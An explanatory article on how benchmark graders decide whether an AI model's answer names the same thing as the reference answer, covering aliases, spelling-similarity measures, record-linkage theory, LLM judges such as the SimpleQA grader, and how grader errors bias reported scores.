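# Judging answer equivalence in evaluations when names and spellings vary

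## What it means for two answers to name the same thing

In the testing of AI systems, a model's answer is equivalent to the official answer when both name the same thing. When a test asks for the name of a person, city, drug or film, for example, a human or automated grader has to judge equivalence for every reply, because models often give the name in a form that the answer key lacks. The key may have "Napoleon's" where the model writes "Napoleon".

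Each judgment starts from a question, a *reference answer*, which the benchmark treats as correct, and a *candidate answer*, which comes from the model under evaluation. A *grader* is any procedure that uses these to accept or reject the candidate. Some graders are rules for comparing strings. Others are *LLM judges*, language models that read the question and both answers and reply with a verdict. Grading is harder when the answer key is short. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) points out that datasets often list a single reference answer, so a model that gives the right answer under another name gets no credit.

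### Same spelling, same thing

A name can vary in several ways and still refer to the same thing. It may contain a typo, such as "Marteenez" for "Martinez", an example from McDonald's teaching slides, *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage*. A name transliterated from another script often has more than one accepted spelling, so the same Russian composer may be listed as Tchaikovsky in one catalogue and Chaikovsky in another. A name may also be abbreviated, as "WHO" is for the World Health Organization.

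An *alias* is another accepted name for the same person or thing, and its spelling may be completely different. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) gives an example from a dataset built on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The clue describes a writer's article about his riverboat days, and the reference answer is "Mark Twain". Most automatic scoring would mark "Samuel Clemens" wrong, although that was Twain's real name.

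Two answers can also share a spelling and name different things. Voorhees gives an example in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, which covers a yearly contest for question-answering systems run by the US standards institute NIST. Human assessors rejected an answer about the Taj Mahal casino when the question was about "the Taj Mahal". Similar spellings can mislead too. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) describe a system that correctly named the screenwriter of *The Terminal*, then read some passages about *The Terminator* and changed its answer to a different writer. Spelling is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, of whether two answers name the same thing, but a grader that treats it as the definition will accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

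Some questions ask for the name itself. "Mark Twain" identifies the right man but is a wrong answer to "What name was Mark Twain born with?" It can be hard to tell whether a question asks for a particular name. The judge prompt in *HybridResearcher* (2026) contains a worked example about the name of a UEFA football competition that ran from 1971, and it counts the competition's current name as correct. A stricter grader could fairly hold that the question asked for the old name.

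### The question sets the detail required

"Paris" and "France" may both be correct answers to "Where is the Louvre?", but only "Paris" answers "In which city is the Louvre?" A grader that compares the two answers without reading the question cannot get both cases right.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, built this dependence into a definition. Their material came from SQuAD, a dataset whose questions have answers in a Wikipedia passage. A candidate is good in place of the reference if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage:

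- it keeps all the relevant information in the reference;
- it adds nothing misleading and no excess of superfluous detail.

When a question asks which types of teachers are retiring, "secondary school" can mean the same as "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers.

A candidate answer can be equivalent to a reference answer even if the reverse is not true. Asked what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, one system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", while the reference answer was "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted the system's answer as an improvement. If the two answers were swapped, the candidate would leave out a relevant cause. People can apply the definition fairly consistently. Among pairs without an exact match, Bulian and colleagues' raters judged 55% equivalent, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.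 However, these raters had the passage to consult, and graders of open questions often don't.

Other benchmarks use different rules. The judge prompt that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used denies credit to answers broader or narrower than the reference. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra details that don't change or contradict the answer. If a question asks where a painter was born, the reference is "Paris" and the candidate is "Montmartre", the first prompt rejects the candidate as narrower, while the definition from *Tomayto, Tomahto* could accept it. Two graders could therefore disagree without either making a factual error. Benchmark authors have to choose a rule before a grader's error rate means much.

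Writers of trivia questions deal with this by stating the level of detail in advance. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger report that trivia style guides call for phrases such as "day and month required", and a good answer key lists what to accept and what to refuse. For a physics question whose answer is "potential energy", one key lists "electrical potential energy" as acceptable and "potential" alone as unacceptable. Benchmarks for AI systems are often less precise. The 2004 TREC questions included "Where was Franz Kafka born?", and "Prague", "Bohemia" and "Austria-Hungary" are all true answers.

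### Pairs that the text cannot settle

Under the same physics key, if a player says only "energy", the moderator prompts, which means asking the player to be more specific. The moderator doesn't yet rule the answer right or wrong, because it fits the key but isn't specific enough to decide. Equally incomplete answers occur in benchmarks that grade stored answers, where there is nobody to prompt.

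McDonald's examples of possible duplicates in an address list include a John A Smith of 16 Main Street, aged 16, and a J H Smith of 16 Main St, aged 17. They could be one boy, entered twice with a mistake in the initial, or two brothers, and deciding which requires information beyond the two entries. Ambiguous questions cause the same problem. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger cite a question that asks in what year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The answer key lists 1960 and 1980, when the men's ice hockey team won, but omits 1998, when the women's team won. Whether "1998" is correct depends on which team the questioner meant, which the question doesn't specify.

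For such pairs, "undetermined" is a legitimate third verdict. It means that the question, the reference and the candidate do not together show whether the answer is right, though a person with a reference book or the source passage might still find out. Some benchmarks have extra verdicts that describe the reply rather than the grader's evidence. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) uses "not attempted" for replies that offer no answer, and the TREC assessors had separate labels for answers with surplus text and for answers that the cited document did not support.

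Many LLM judges have no such option. The prompt in *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) ends its rules with "If unsure, output false." In *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (2025), a benchmark of tip-of-the-tongue searches, an answer that could refer to several things counts as incorrect. This is defensible when the candidate answer is vague, because a name that could mean two people identifies neither, and the model could have been more specific. But when the question is loose, or the judge doesn't know the alias, the same rule counts the judge's uncertainty against the model.

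A judge that is allowed to call an answer ambiguous may still rarely do so. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues let their judge reply "ambiguous", which they then scored as incorrect. The judge gave that reply for two of about 77,600 revised answers and for none of the 25,870 first drafts. A human annotator who labelled 960 of the answers marked 14 as unsure, about 1.5%. The human sample had a different mix of questions, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the mix alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

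People do not always agree on cases that look clear either. At TREC, two assessors judged each short answer and a third person settled their disagreements. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but that comparisons between systems stayed stable. The judgments are therefore useful for comparing systems, but interpreting a system's score on its own also requires counting the judging errors.

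### Counting a grader's errors

Suppose people have checked every answer and resolved the doubtful ones. The table below uses invented data to show one grader's verdicts on a model's 2,000 candidate answers to hard questions. Of these answers, 60 are correct.

| Invented example | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 54 | 58 | 112 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 1,882 | 1,888 |
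| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

A *false match* is an acceptance of an answer that names something else; there are 58. A *missed match* is a rejection of an answer that names the right thing; there are 6. Four proportions follow from the table:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts: 54 of 60, or 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects: 1,882 of 1,940, or 97%.
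- *Precision* is the share of its acceptances that are right: 54 of 112, or 48%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all candidate answers that are truly correct: 60 of 2,000, or 3%.

The grader judges 96.8% of the answers correctly, but more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong. It reports a score of 5.6% (112 of 2,000) when the true score is 3%. The grader's *net bias* is the reported rate minus the rate that people find on the same answers, here +2.6 percentage points.

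The cause is the lopsided mix. There are about 32 wrong answers for every correct one, so even a small rate of error on the wrong ones produces a lot of false matches:

reported rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

With these figures the first term is 0.027 and the second 0.029. The second term consists entirely of false matches, and it would hardly shrink if the model got nothing right at all. (A later section runs the equation backwards to correct a reported score.)

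Real data show how much the base rate matters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, compares an LLM judge with human raters on answers from GPT-4o. The judge and the humans agreed that 61.2% of the answers were correct and 27.1% were incorrect. The judge alone accepted 0.9%, and the humans alone accepted 10.8%. Specificity is therefore 96.8%, almost exactly that of the invented grader. But the humans judged 72% of these answers correct, so precision is 98.6% instead of 48%, and the net bias is minus 9.9 points. This judge was typically too strict. It could reject an answer that was consistent with the facts but underspecified, where a human rater would accept it. Answers about statutes are seldom bare names, so these rates may not carry over to name matching, though the same arithmetic applies.

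### Record linkage

Voorhees and Tice noted that question answering has no equivalent of the document identifiers used in testing search engines, where a grader can look up a returned document's number in a list. Statisticians have faced the same problem for decades in *record linkage*, which means deciding which records in one or more files refer to the same entity when no shared identifier exists. Fair's *Generalized Record Linkage System* (2004) traces the term to a 1946 talk by Halbert Dunn, head of vital statistics in the United States. Howard Newcombe, a geneticist at Atomic Energy of Canada, led the first large computer trial because he wanted to trace the effects of radiation through families. In 1959 Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, described matching 34,138 births in British Columbia to 114,471 marriages to find which couple each child belonged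 to. Surnames changed spelling between records, first and second names were swapped, and people misstated ages and birthplaces; about one true link in ten for live births had some such discrepancy. Couples with two common surnames could fit several marriages. The computer therefore combined the evidence from several items and gave more weight to agreement on rare details. Two records that both list a husband born in Switzerland and a wife born in New Zealand are much more likely to describe the same couple than two that list both spouses as born in British Columbia. From a check of about a fifth of the files, the team estimated that the method found 98.3% of the possible links, with 0.7% contamination by spurious ones.

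Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, supplied the theory ten years later in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). They started from the observation that two different people can produce identical records and one person can produce two different ones. Their rule classifies each pair of records as a link, a non-link, or, when the evidence is insufficient, a "possible link". The user limits how often the rule may link records that belong to different people and how often it may separate records that belong to the same person. The best rule within those limits leaves the fewest pairs undecided, because each undecided pair needs expensive work by hand. Fellegi and Sunter proved that such a rule exists and showed how to construct it from match weights, which measure how strongly each agreement or disagreement counts for or against a match.

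In grading, the pair of records becomes a reference answer and a candidate answer. A link is an acceptance, a non-link is a rejection, and a possible link is the verdict "undetermined", which goes to a person for what record linkers call *clerical review*. Linking records of two different people is a false match, and failing to link two records of the same person is a missed match. The two tasks differ most in the amount of evidence. Newcombe's computer could compare two surnames, two birthplaces, two initials, often two ages and a place of registration, while a grader may have only one name and the question that prompted it.

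## Matching by spelling rules and lists of accepted names

The simplest grader accepts an answer only if it matches the reference answer character for character. This rule, *exact match*, rejects "napoleon" for "Napoleon", so graders usually *normalise* both strings first. Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, gives the usual steps: convert everything to lower case, then remove punctuation and very common words such as "the". Some graders also replace accented letters with plain ones, so that "Dvořák" matches "Dvorak".

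Normalisation removes little more than differences in typing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question with the reference answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model may reply "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and normalisation turns both into "fbi", which still doesn't match. Names vary even in official records. In *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, Winkler compared records from a rehearsal for the 1990 US census with those from a follow-up survey. Among pairs of records known to describe the same person, only about 76% of first names and 86% of last names matched exactly.

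Exact match rejects almost every correct answer when a chatbot answers in a sentence. *Return of EM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several graders with human verdicts on answers from five systems. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, people accepted 78.8% of ChatGPT-4's answers and exact match accepted none. *Soft exact match*, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, accepted 62.2%. It could wrongly accept "Joe Biden is not the president" when the reference is "Joe Biden", but such errors seem to be rare. In 100 answers to science questions, Lee and colleagues found only two wrong ones that contained the reference, and both listed several options.

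### Lists of aliases

A matching rule needs a list of accepted names to recognize a name with a different spelling. Si and colleagues built such lists automatically by looking up each reference answer in Freebase, a database of entities, and adding every alias recorded there. For "Sun Life Stadium", this added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Land Shark Stadium" and three other names. The average number of accepted answers per question on Natural Questions rose from 1.7 to 13. With the longer lists, the same model's exact-match score rose by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD. It rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, for which Si and colleagues used aliases from Wikipedia. They then checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset by hand and judged 145 of the 150 correct.

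An alias list doesn't depend on the question, which explains some of its errors. The list included "France" as an alias of "Paris" when the question asked for a city, and "Everton F. C." as an alias of "the people's club" when the question asked for the football club's semi-official nickname. Such errors were more common when Si and colleagues used the lists to find extra training passages, where 16 of 50 additions for SQuAD were wrong.

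*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) took aliases from Wikidata, which lists "The Bard" as another name for William Shakespeare. Huang used the links in Wikipedia, because a link's visible text often refers to the target article by a different name. Filtering left about 5.8 million pairs of names. In a check of 50 examples from a stricter version of the dataset, half of them deliberate non-matches, 2% were mislabeled.

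Even a long list is incomplete. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares a matcher that uses a synonym list with an LLM judge on 17,722 pairs of a recorded fact and a written note. The matcher found the fact in 56.5% of pairs and the judge in 81.3%. In 2,994 pairs the note used a term that was not on the list, and in another 1,592 it only paraphrased the fact. In only 1.1% of pairs did the matcher find a fact that the judge rejected. No person reviewed the disagreements to decide which method was right, so part of the gap could be because the judge was too lenient. The two methods can be combined, as in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, where an LLM judge receives the alias list along with the reference.

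### Expanding a list by type of answer

Lee and colleagues started from the observation that the ways in which an answer varies depend on what kind of thing it is. A date can change order or lose its day and month, a running time can change units, and a person can gain a middle name or a nickname. Their method has four steps:

1. Name-recognition software sorts the reference answers into 19 types, such as person, date and organisation.
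2. For each type, the researchers choose eight example questions and write out the accepted answers by hand.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads the examples for the right type and writes more accepted forms of the reference.
4. Soft exact match compares each candidate answer with the enlarged list.

In Natural Questions, the average list grew from 1.7 to 15.2 accepted answers for dates and from 2.0 to 7.6 for people. The table compares the results with human verdicts. The last column gives the range of net bias across the five systems, in percentage points.

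| Grader | Agreement with people, Natural Questions | Agreement with people, TriviaQA | Net bias, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft exact match, original answers | 84.1% | 86.8% | −16.6 to −9.8 |
| With Freebase aliases | 85.0% | 88.9% | −14.1 to −8.9 |
| With GPT-3.5 expansion, no examples | 82.0% | 88.6% | −1.1 to +5.0 |
| With expansion by type | 87.9% | 92.8% | −2.6 to −0.3 |
| LLM judge (GPT-3.5) | 88.1% | 95.3% | +4.4 to +10.7 |

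On Natural Questions, expansion by type agreed with people almost as often as the judge did, and its scores were much closer to the true ones than the judge's were. When the instruction to expand the list came without examples, agreement fell below that of the original answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are names rather than numbers, ready-made Wikipedia lists reached 91.6% agreement, so expansion by type added little. The judge and the systems under test date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current judges.

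Lee and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the expansion turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The expansion itself was at fault in 47, mostly with dates. For one television premiere, the reference answer was "September 19, 2017" and the model had added "2017" to the list of accepted answers, so the grader accepted "September 5th, 2017". The handwritten examples make this error more likely. The one for "January 12, 2009" lists "2009" as acceptable, and the one for Shakespeare's mother, Mary Arden, lists "Mary", so soft exact match would accept an answer that named any other Mary.

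*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) tried to write down the rules that an alias list leaves out, adapting seven from quiz competitions. One accepts widely known aliases, for example, and another requires exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation. A small classifier predicts the question type and which rules apply, and combines these predictions with word overlap. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" have the same overlap score, but the classifier can accept the first and reject the second. *PEDANTS* graded 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost $120. GPT-4 was still the better grader overall. *PEDANTS* had a small vocabulary and could not connect "cold" with "chilly".

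### Measuring how similar two spellings are

No list can include every typo, so some graders measure similarity and accept any answer that scores above a cut-off. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Turning "Marteenez" into "Martinez" takes two edits, deleting one "e" and changing the next to "i".

A computer finds the minimum by starting with the first letters and working up to the full strings. Write e(i, j) for the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. Then e(i, 0) = i, e(0, j) = j, and

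e(i, j) = the smallest of: e(i−1, j) + 1; e(i, j−1) + 1; e(i−1, j−1) + d

where d is 0 if the two letters at positions i and j are the same and 1 if they differ. To turn the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, divides it by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1.

*Jaro–Winkler similarity*, which the US Census Bureau developed for matching names, is more tolerant of letters in the wrong order. Let m and n be the lengths of the shorter and longer strings. A letter counts as shared if it occurs in both strings at positions less than n/2 apart (rounded down). Let c be the number of shared letters and t the number of transpositions, which is half the number of shared letters that are out of order, rounded down. The basic score is

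J = ⅓ × (c/m + c/n + (c − t)/c)

or 0 if the strings share no letters. Winkler's addition rewards strings that begin alike, because typists make fewer mistakes at the start of a name:

JW = J + p × (1 − J)/10

where p is the number of identical letters at the start, up to four. Yancey works through "barnes" and "anderson". They share five letters, three of them out of order, so t is 1 and J is ⅓ × (5/6 + 5/8 + 4/5), or 0.75. There is no shared beginning to add a bonus. Edit distance gives the same two surnames a similarity of only 0.25.

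Yancey saw no theoretical way to determine which measure was best, and so tested the measures on census data. The true pairs were differently spelled names from records of the same person, and the rest were random pairs of names. At a cut-off that accepted 0.12% of the random pairs, the best version of Jaro–Winkler recognised only 44% to 49% of the true pairs in the 1990 files. Record linkers can tolerate this miss rate because they have other evidence. When Winkler added the basic Jaro measure to software that also compared addresses, ages and other details, the software automatically found 9,276 of the 10,291 true matches in St Louis, up from 7,899. False matches rose from 16 to 23.

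*Phonetic codes* group names by sound. The National Archives' *The Soundex Indexing System* describes the code that the United States used to index census records. Soundex keeps the first letter of a surname, drops the vowels along with H, W and Y, and gives similar consonants the same digit, up to three digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S-530. Soundex can give two spellings of the same name different codes if their first letters differ, as with "Tchaikovsky" (T-221) and "Chaikovsky" (C-212). It can also give different names the same code, as with "Robert" and "Rupert" (both R-163).

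Other rules work on whole words, or *tokens*. In the software library RapidFuzz, the *token-sort* rule sorts the words of each string alphabetically and scores the similarity of the results from 0 to 100, so the order of a first name and surname doesn't matter. The *token-set* rule compares the words that the strings share with the words left over. If every word of one string also occurs in the other, the score is 100, regardless of any extra words. For example, "Fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" scores 100 against "fuzzy was a bear".

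These rules can disagree about a single pair of names. Suppose a question asks for the sixth US president. The reference is "John Quincy Adams" and the model answers "John Adams", the name of his father, the second president. The table also includes a correct answer from Si and colleagues, "Tim Cook" for "Timothy Donald Cook".

| Rule | "John Adams" for "John Quincy Adams" (wrong) | "Tim Cook" for "Timothy Donald Cook" (right) |
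|---|---|---|
| Exact match | reject | reject |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Jaro–Winkler | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Soundex code of surname | same | same |
| Token-sort | 74 | 59 |
| Token-set | 100 | 67 |

With a cut-off at 90% of the maximum score, Jaro–Winkler and token-set accept the wrong president, John Adams, while edit distance and token-sort reject him. All four measures score John Adams higher than Tim Cook, which is a right answer, so no cut-off can accept Tim Cook and reject John Adams. A good alias list can do both.

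### Six matchers and 201 human judgments

The choice of matching rule can determine a study's main result. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, local businesses and toys, and measured how often they recommended something that wasn't in the catalogue. The catalogues came from MovieLens (62,423 films), Yelp (150,346 businesses) and Amazon (890,874 toys and games). A grader had to match each recommended title to a catalogue entry that might be spelled differently. For the same model outputs, the share of Amazon recommendations that appeared to be missing from the catalogue varied more than tenfold depending on the matcher.

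Ravikumar therefore tested the matchers before using one. For each of 205 recommendations, an annotator saw eight possible catalogue entries and marked which one, if any, was the same item. Four cases stayed undecided and were dropped, leaving 201. The six matchers then worked from the same eight entries. They included a trivial matcher that accepts everything and an LLM judge that picks an entry or answers that none fits.

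| Matcher | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | F1 | Net bias, Yelp | Net bias, Amazon | Net bias, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.642 | 1.000 | 0.782 | +0.350 | +0.526 | +0.358 |
| Exact match, accents ignored | 0.970 | 0.496 | 0.656 | −0.188 | −0.423 | −0.313 |
| Token-set, cut-off 90 | 0.778 | 0.953 | 0.857 | +0.050 | +0.282 | +0.144 |
| Token-sort, cut-off 90 | 0.964 | 0.620 | 0.755 | −0.175 | −0.372 | −0.229 |
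| Rules on surface form | 0.988 | 0.651 | 0.785 | −0.163 | −0.372 | −0.219 |
| LLM judge | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.904 | −0.075 | −0.013 | −0.040 |

Exact match missed about half of the items that the annotator found. Token-sort missed alternative titles, such as "Se7en" for a film that MovieLens lists as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". The token-set rule, which Ravikumar describes as the most common choice in this field, accepted 27 of the 41 Amazon items that the annotator had marked as absent, because a short catalogue entry matched any longer title that contained its words. In practice, researchers run the rule against the whole catalogue rather than eight entries, which gives it more chances to make a false match. Run that way, it placed 93.8% of the Amazon sample in the catalogue, while the annotator placed about half there.

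### Why F1 could not choose between them

Researchers often choose a grader by its *F1 score*, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + false matches + missed matches)

False matches and missed matches enter this formula as a sum, so F1 is the same whichever way the errors lean. A reported rate depends on the difference between them:

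net bias = (false matches − missed matches) / all answers

In the table, accepting everything makes 72 false matches and misses none, while the surface-form rules make one false match and miss 45. Their F1 scores are almost identical, 0.782 and 0.785, but accepting everything overstates the share of real items by 36 points and the surface-form rules understate it by 22. Accepting everything also has a higher F1 than token-sort. Ravikumar wanted to publish a rate, and so chose the LLM judge, which had the smallest worst-case net bias across the catalogues. Its worst was 0.075, while the other matchers' ranged from 0.282 to 0.526. On Yelp, however, token-set had a slightly higher F1 and a smaller net bias than the judge.

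Lee and colleagues' results contain a similar case. On GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions, the list expanded by type was wrong in 13.2% of verdicts and the LLM judge in 14.8%, but the net bias was −0.3 points for the list and +10.7 for the judge. A researcher who looked only at agreement with people would have found the two methods about equally accurate.

A judge with a low net bias can still give unreliable individual verdicts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ravikumar's judge made 8 false matches and 16 missed matches, yet its net bias was only −4 points. On Amazon, the published rates imply 8 false matches and 9 missed matches among 78 items, so more than a fifth of the verdicts were wrong even though the net bias was about one point.

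How far the errors cancel also depends on the base rate, which was close to one half in the Amazon sample. If only 10% of the recommended toys existed, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would estimate that about 25% did. A net bias measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for a much better or worse model.

### How the labels could mislead

Ravikumar discarded a first round of labels because the matcher under test had supplied the catalogue entries shown to the annotator. When the matcher overlooked the right entry, the annotator could not record a miss. Estimated recall was exactly 1.0 in the catalogue where that matcher made the most errors. For the second round, Ravikumar built a separate search index. Half of it looks for rare words and is independent of the matchers. The other half ranks entries by the same kind of spelling similarity that some of the matchers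 use, so an entry that both halves overlook still counts as absent.

Other limits remain:

- One person made all the labels, and only three of the MovieLens labels were for films outside the catalogue. That is too few for the standard Rogan–Gladen correction, which pushed three of the four models' MovieLens rates below zero.
- The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the annotator. Ravikumar relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden, and 94.9% of the labels stayed the same. But half of the entries on the form had also changed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the verdict.
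- The judge was a Claude model, and so was one of the four recommenders. Its net bias was about the same for Claude's recommendations as for the others', but on Amazon this comparison rested on only 14 Claude items.
- The judge handled items in batches of ten and sometimes skipped one. The software counted each skipped item as absent, which affected about 1% of verdicts.

The same 201 labels were also used both to choose the judge and to estimate its error, which tends to make the chosen judge's error look smaller than it is. The Amazon gap between the judge and the next-best matcher, 0.013 against 0.282, is too wide for this bias to explain. Exact rates are less certain. The estimated share of recommended Amazon toys that didn't exist, anchored to the human labels, was 51.1%, with an interval from 41.5% to 60.7%.

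### Where spelling rules still work well

Strict rules are usually right when they accept an answer. In Ravikumar's test, exact match had a precision of 0.970 and the surface-form rules 0.988, both higher than the judge's 0.934. This makes strict rules a good first pass. *KnowledgeBerg* applies exact matching after normalisation, then sends only the remaining items to an LLM judge. For questions that ask for a list, the grader then pairs each answer with at most one reference item, so a model can't earn credit twice by giving two names for the same thing.

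Spelling rules are also fast and cheap. Li and colleagues found that exact match grades 10,000 answers in about three seconds. Expanding an alias list costs money only once. Lee and colleagues paid $1.93 to expand the lists for Natural Questions, while an LLM judge cost about $0.50 for each system it graded, so the expanded lists were cheaper once four systems had been graded. This price advantage has shrunk as models have become cheaper. Ravikumar's 18,833 verdicts cost roughly $12 in 2026, about a twentieth of the price per verdict that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-4 two years earlier.

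The same rule, list and software version give the same verdicts every time, while Ravikumar warns that a second run of the LLM judge would not reproduce every verdict, even at its least random setting. Mistakes made by a rule or list are also easy to trace. When the expanded list wrongly accepted "September 5th, 2017", the cause was the entry "2017", and deleting it would fix the error. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues examined 50 errors by their LLM judge, they could find no understandable reason for 84% of them. In one, the judge accepted an answer that named Jack Nicklaus when the reference was Gary Player.

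## How an LLM judge compares answers, and how often people agree with it

An LLM judge relies on written instructions and what it learned in training about which names refer to the same thing, so it doesn't need a list of accepted names. Several benchmarks have adapted the grading instructions for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). About 24% of its reference answers are people, 10% are places and 33% are dates.

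### One grading call

One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno". Suppose a model replies, "I think it was Michio Sugano." Grading takes four steps:

1. A program inserts the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer into a fixed prompt.
2. The judge, originally a ChatGPT model, reads the prompt. It contains sample replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, sorted by verdict, and then rules for special cases.
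3. The judge returns one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The prompt tells it to write nothing else.
4. The program counts the letters. The simplest score is the share of A's.

The judge has no source document and no alias list. The table shows the instructions that matter most for names.

| Feature of the reply | Instruction | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt personal name | Accept if it is "clearly the same name" | "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung" |
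| Part of a name | Accept if the question implies the rest | "Michelle" for the name of Obama's wife |
| Extra detail | Accept if nothing contradicts the reference | Both daughters' names with their birth dates |
| Extra wrong name | Reject | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" |
| Hedging | Accept if the full answer is there and nothing in the reply is wrong | "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" |
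| No answer | Mark as not attempted | "I don't know" |

The rule on misspelt names gives no way to tell a typo from a different person's name. Its three examples are all acceptable misspellings of Hyung Won Chung, one of the SimpleQA researchers, and it includes no example of a similar name that the judge should reject. One of the three, "Hyun Won Chung", could be another person's correctly spelled name. Sugano is also a real Japanese surname. In the award question, a typo is more likely because the first name matches and the question is so specific, but the judge has to infer this without guidance from the rule.

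The prompt has no rule for aliases. Under its instructions only meaning matters, but the differences it lists as ones to ignore are in capital letters, punctuation, grammar and word order. One of the accepted replies gives the daughters' formal names, Malia Ann and Natasha Marian, but it also includes the names in the reference. So whether the judge accepts "Samuel Clemens" for "Mark Twain" depends on whether it can identify them as the same man.

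Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 300 of its verdicts, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with two. In another check, an annotator who had not worked on the questions before answered 1,000 of them. The grader rejected 56 of the answers, and 15 of those rejections, more than a quarter, were mistakes.

The two results are compatible. The annotator got about 96% of the questions right, so there were few wrong answers to reject. If every answer the grader accepted was right, it missed 15 of 959 correct answers, or 1.6%. The models that Wei and colleagues tested were wrong much more often, so most rejections of their answers were correct.

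A ChatGPT classifier also helped select the questions. Two annotators answered each question independently, and the classifier removed those where it classified the two answers as different. For some of the removed questions, the annotators had probably written the same answer in two ways. If so, the remaining questions are easier to grade than the original set.

### Later changes to the instructions

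Google researchers built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and looked for weak points in the judge's prompt. They had the judge grade each response ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the responses whose grades were most divided. The judge graded inconsistently when replies added information or corrected the question, gave numbers that were nearly right, claimed that the information did not exist, or were evasive. Misspelt names were not among these recurring patterns. This method only detects inconsistent grading, so it would miss a correct alias that the judge rejected all ten times.

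The researchers made three main changes:

- **Numbers.** The old rule required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, but one of the prompt's own examples accepted a height of 1.75 m when the reference was 1.73 m. The new reference answers state an acceptable range. For a question about the number of UN volunteers in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and the range is 8,199 to 8,365, so "8,333" changes from incorrect to correct. Small counts must still match exactly.
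- **Hedging.** A reply may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the judge grades that one. A reply that lists several and doesn't choose is now "not attempted", whereas the old prompt had an example that marked such a list incorrect.
- **Extra detail.** The judge considers only the part of the reply that answers the question and ignores the rest, unless it contradicts the reference.

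These choices can change a model's score without any change in its answers. On a near-final version of the question set, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's headline score from 56.5 to 58.4. The rule on misspelt names and its three examples stayed the same.

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness while building *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions about Korean culture. Their judge, GPT-4o, too often marked wrong answers as "not attempted". For example, one model was asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, and replied that there were no clear records. The answer is the soprano Sumi Jo. Marking wrong answers this way raises the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, which SimpleQA also reports.

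Ko and colleagues added counter-examples to the judge's prompt to show that false claims of missing records, answers about the wrong entity and garbled text are incorrect. On one model's outputs, the judge's agreement with human experts on whether an answer was "not attempted" or "incorrect" rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. This is a large gain from a few examples, but it concerns only the labelling of failed answers and doesn't show that the judge became better at recognising correct names.

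GPT-4o-mini made the same kind of error in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). The judge and a human annotator disagreed on 16 of 100 responses about whether the model had declined to answer. In 10 of the 16, only the judge labeled the response a refusal.

One part of Google's FACTS benchmark suite tests how well models answer factual questions without a search tool. Its judge may answer "unknown" when it can't determine whether the response and the reference agree, a verdict close to "undetermined" in record linkage. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that adding this label improved the grader's already high accuracy, but they don't say by how much.

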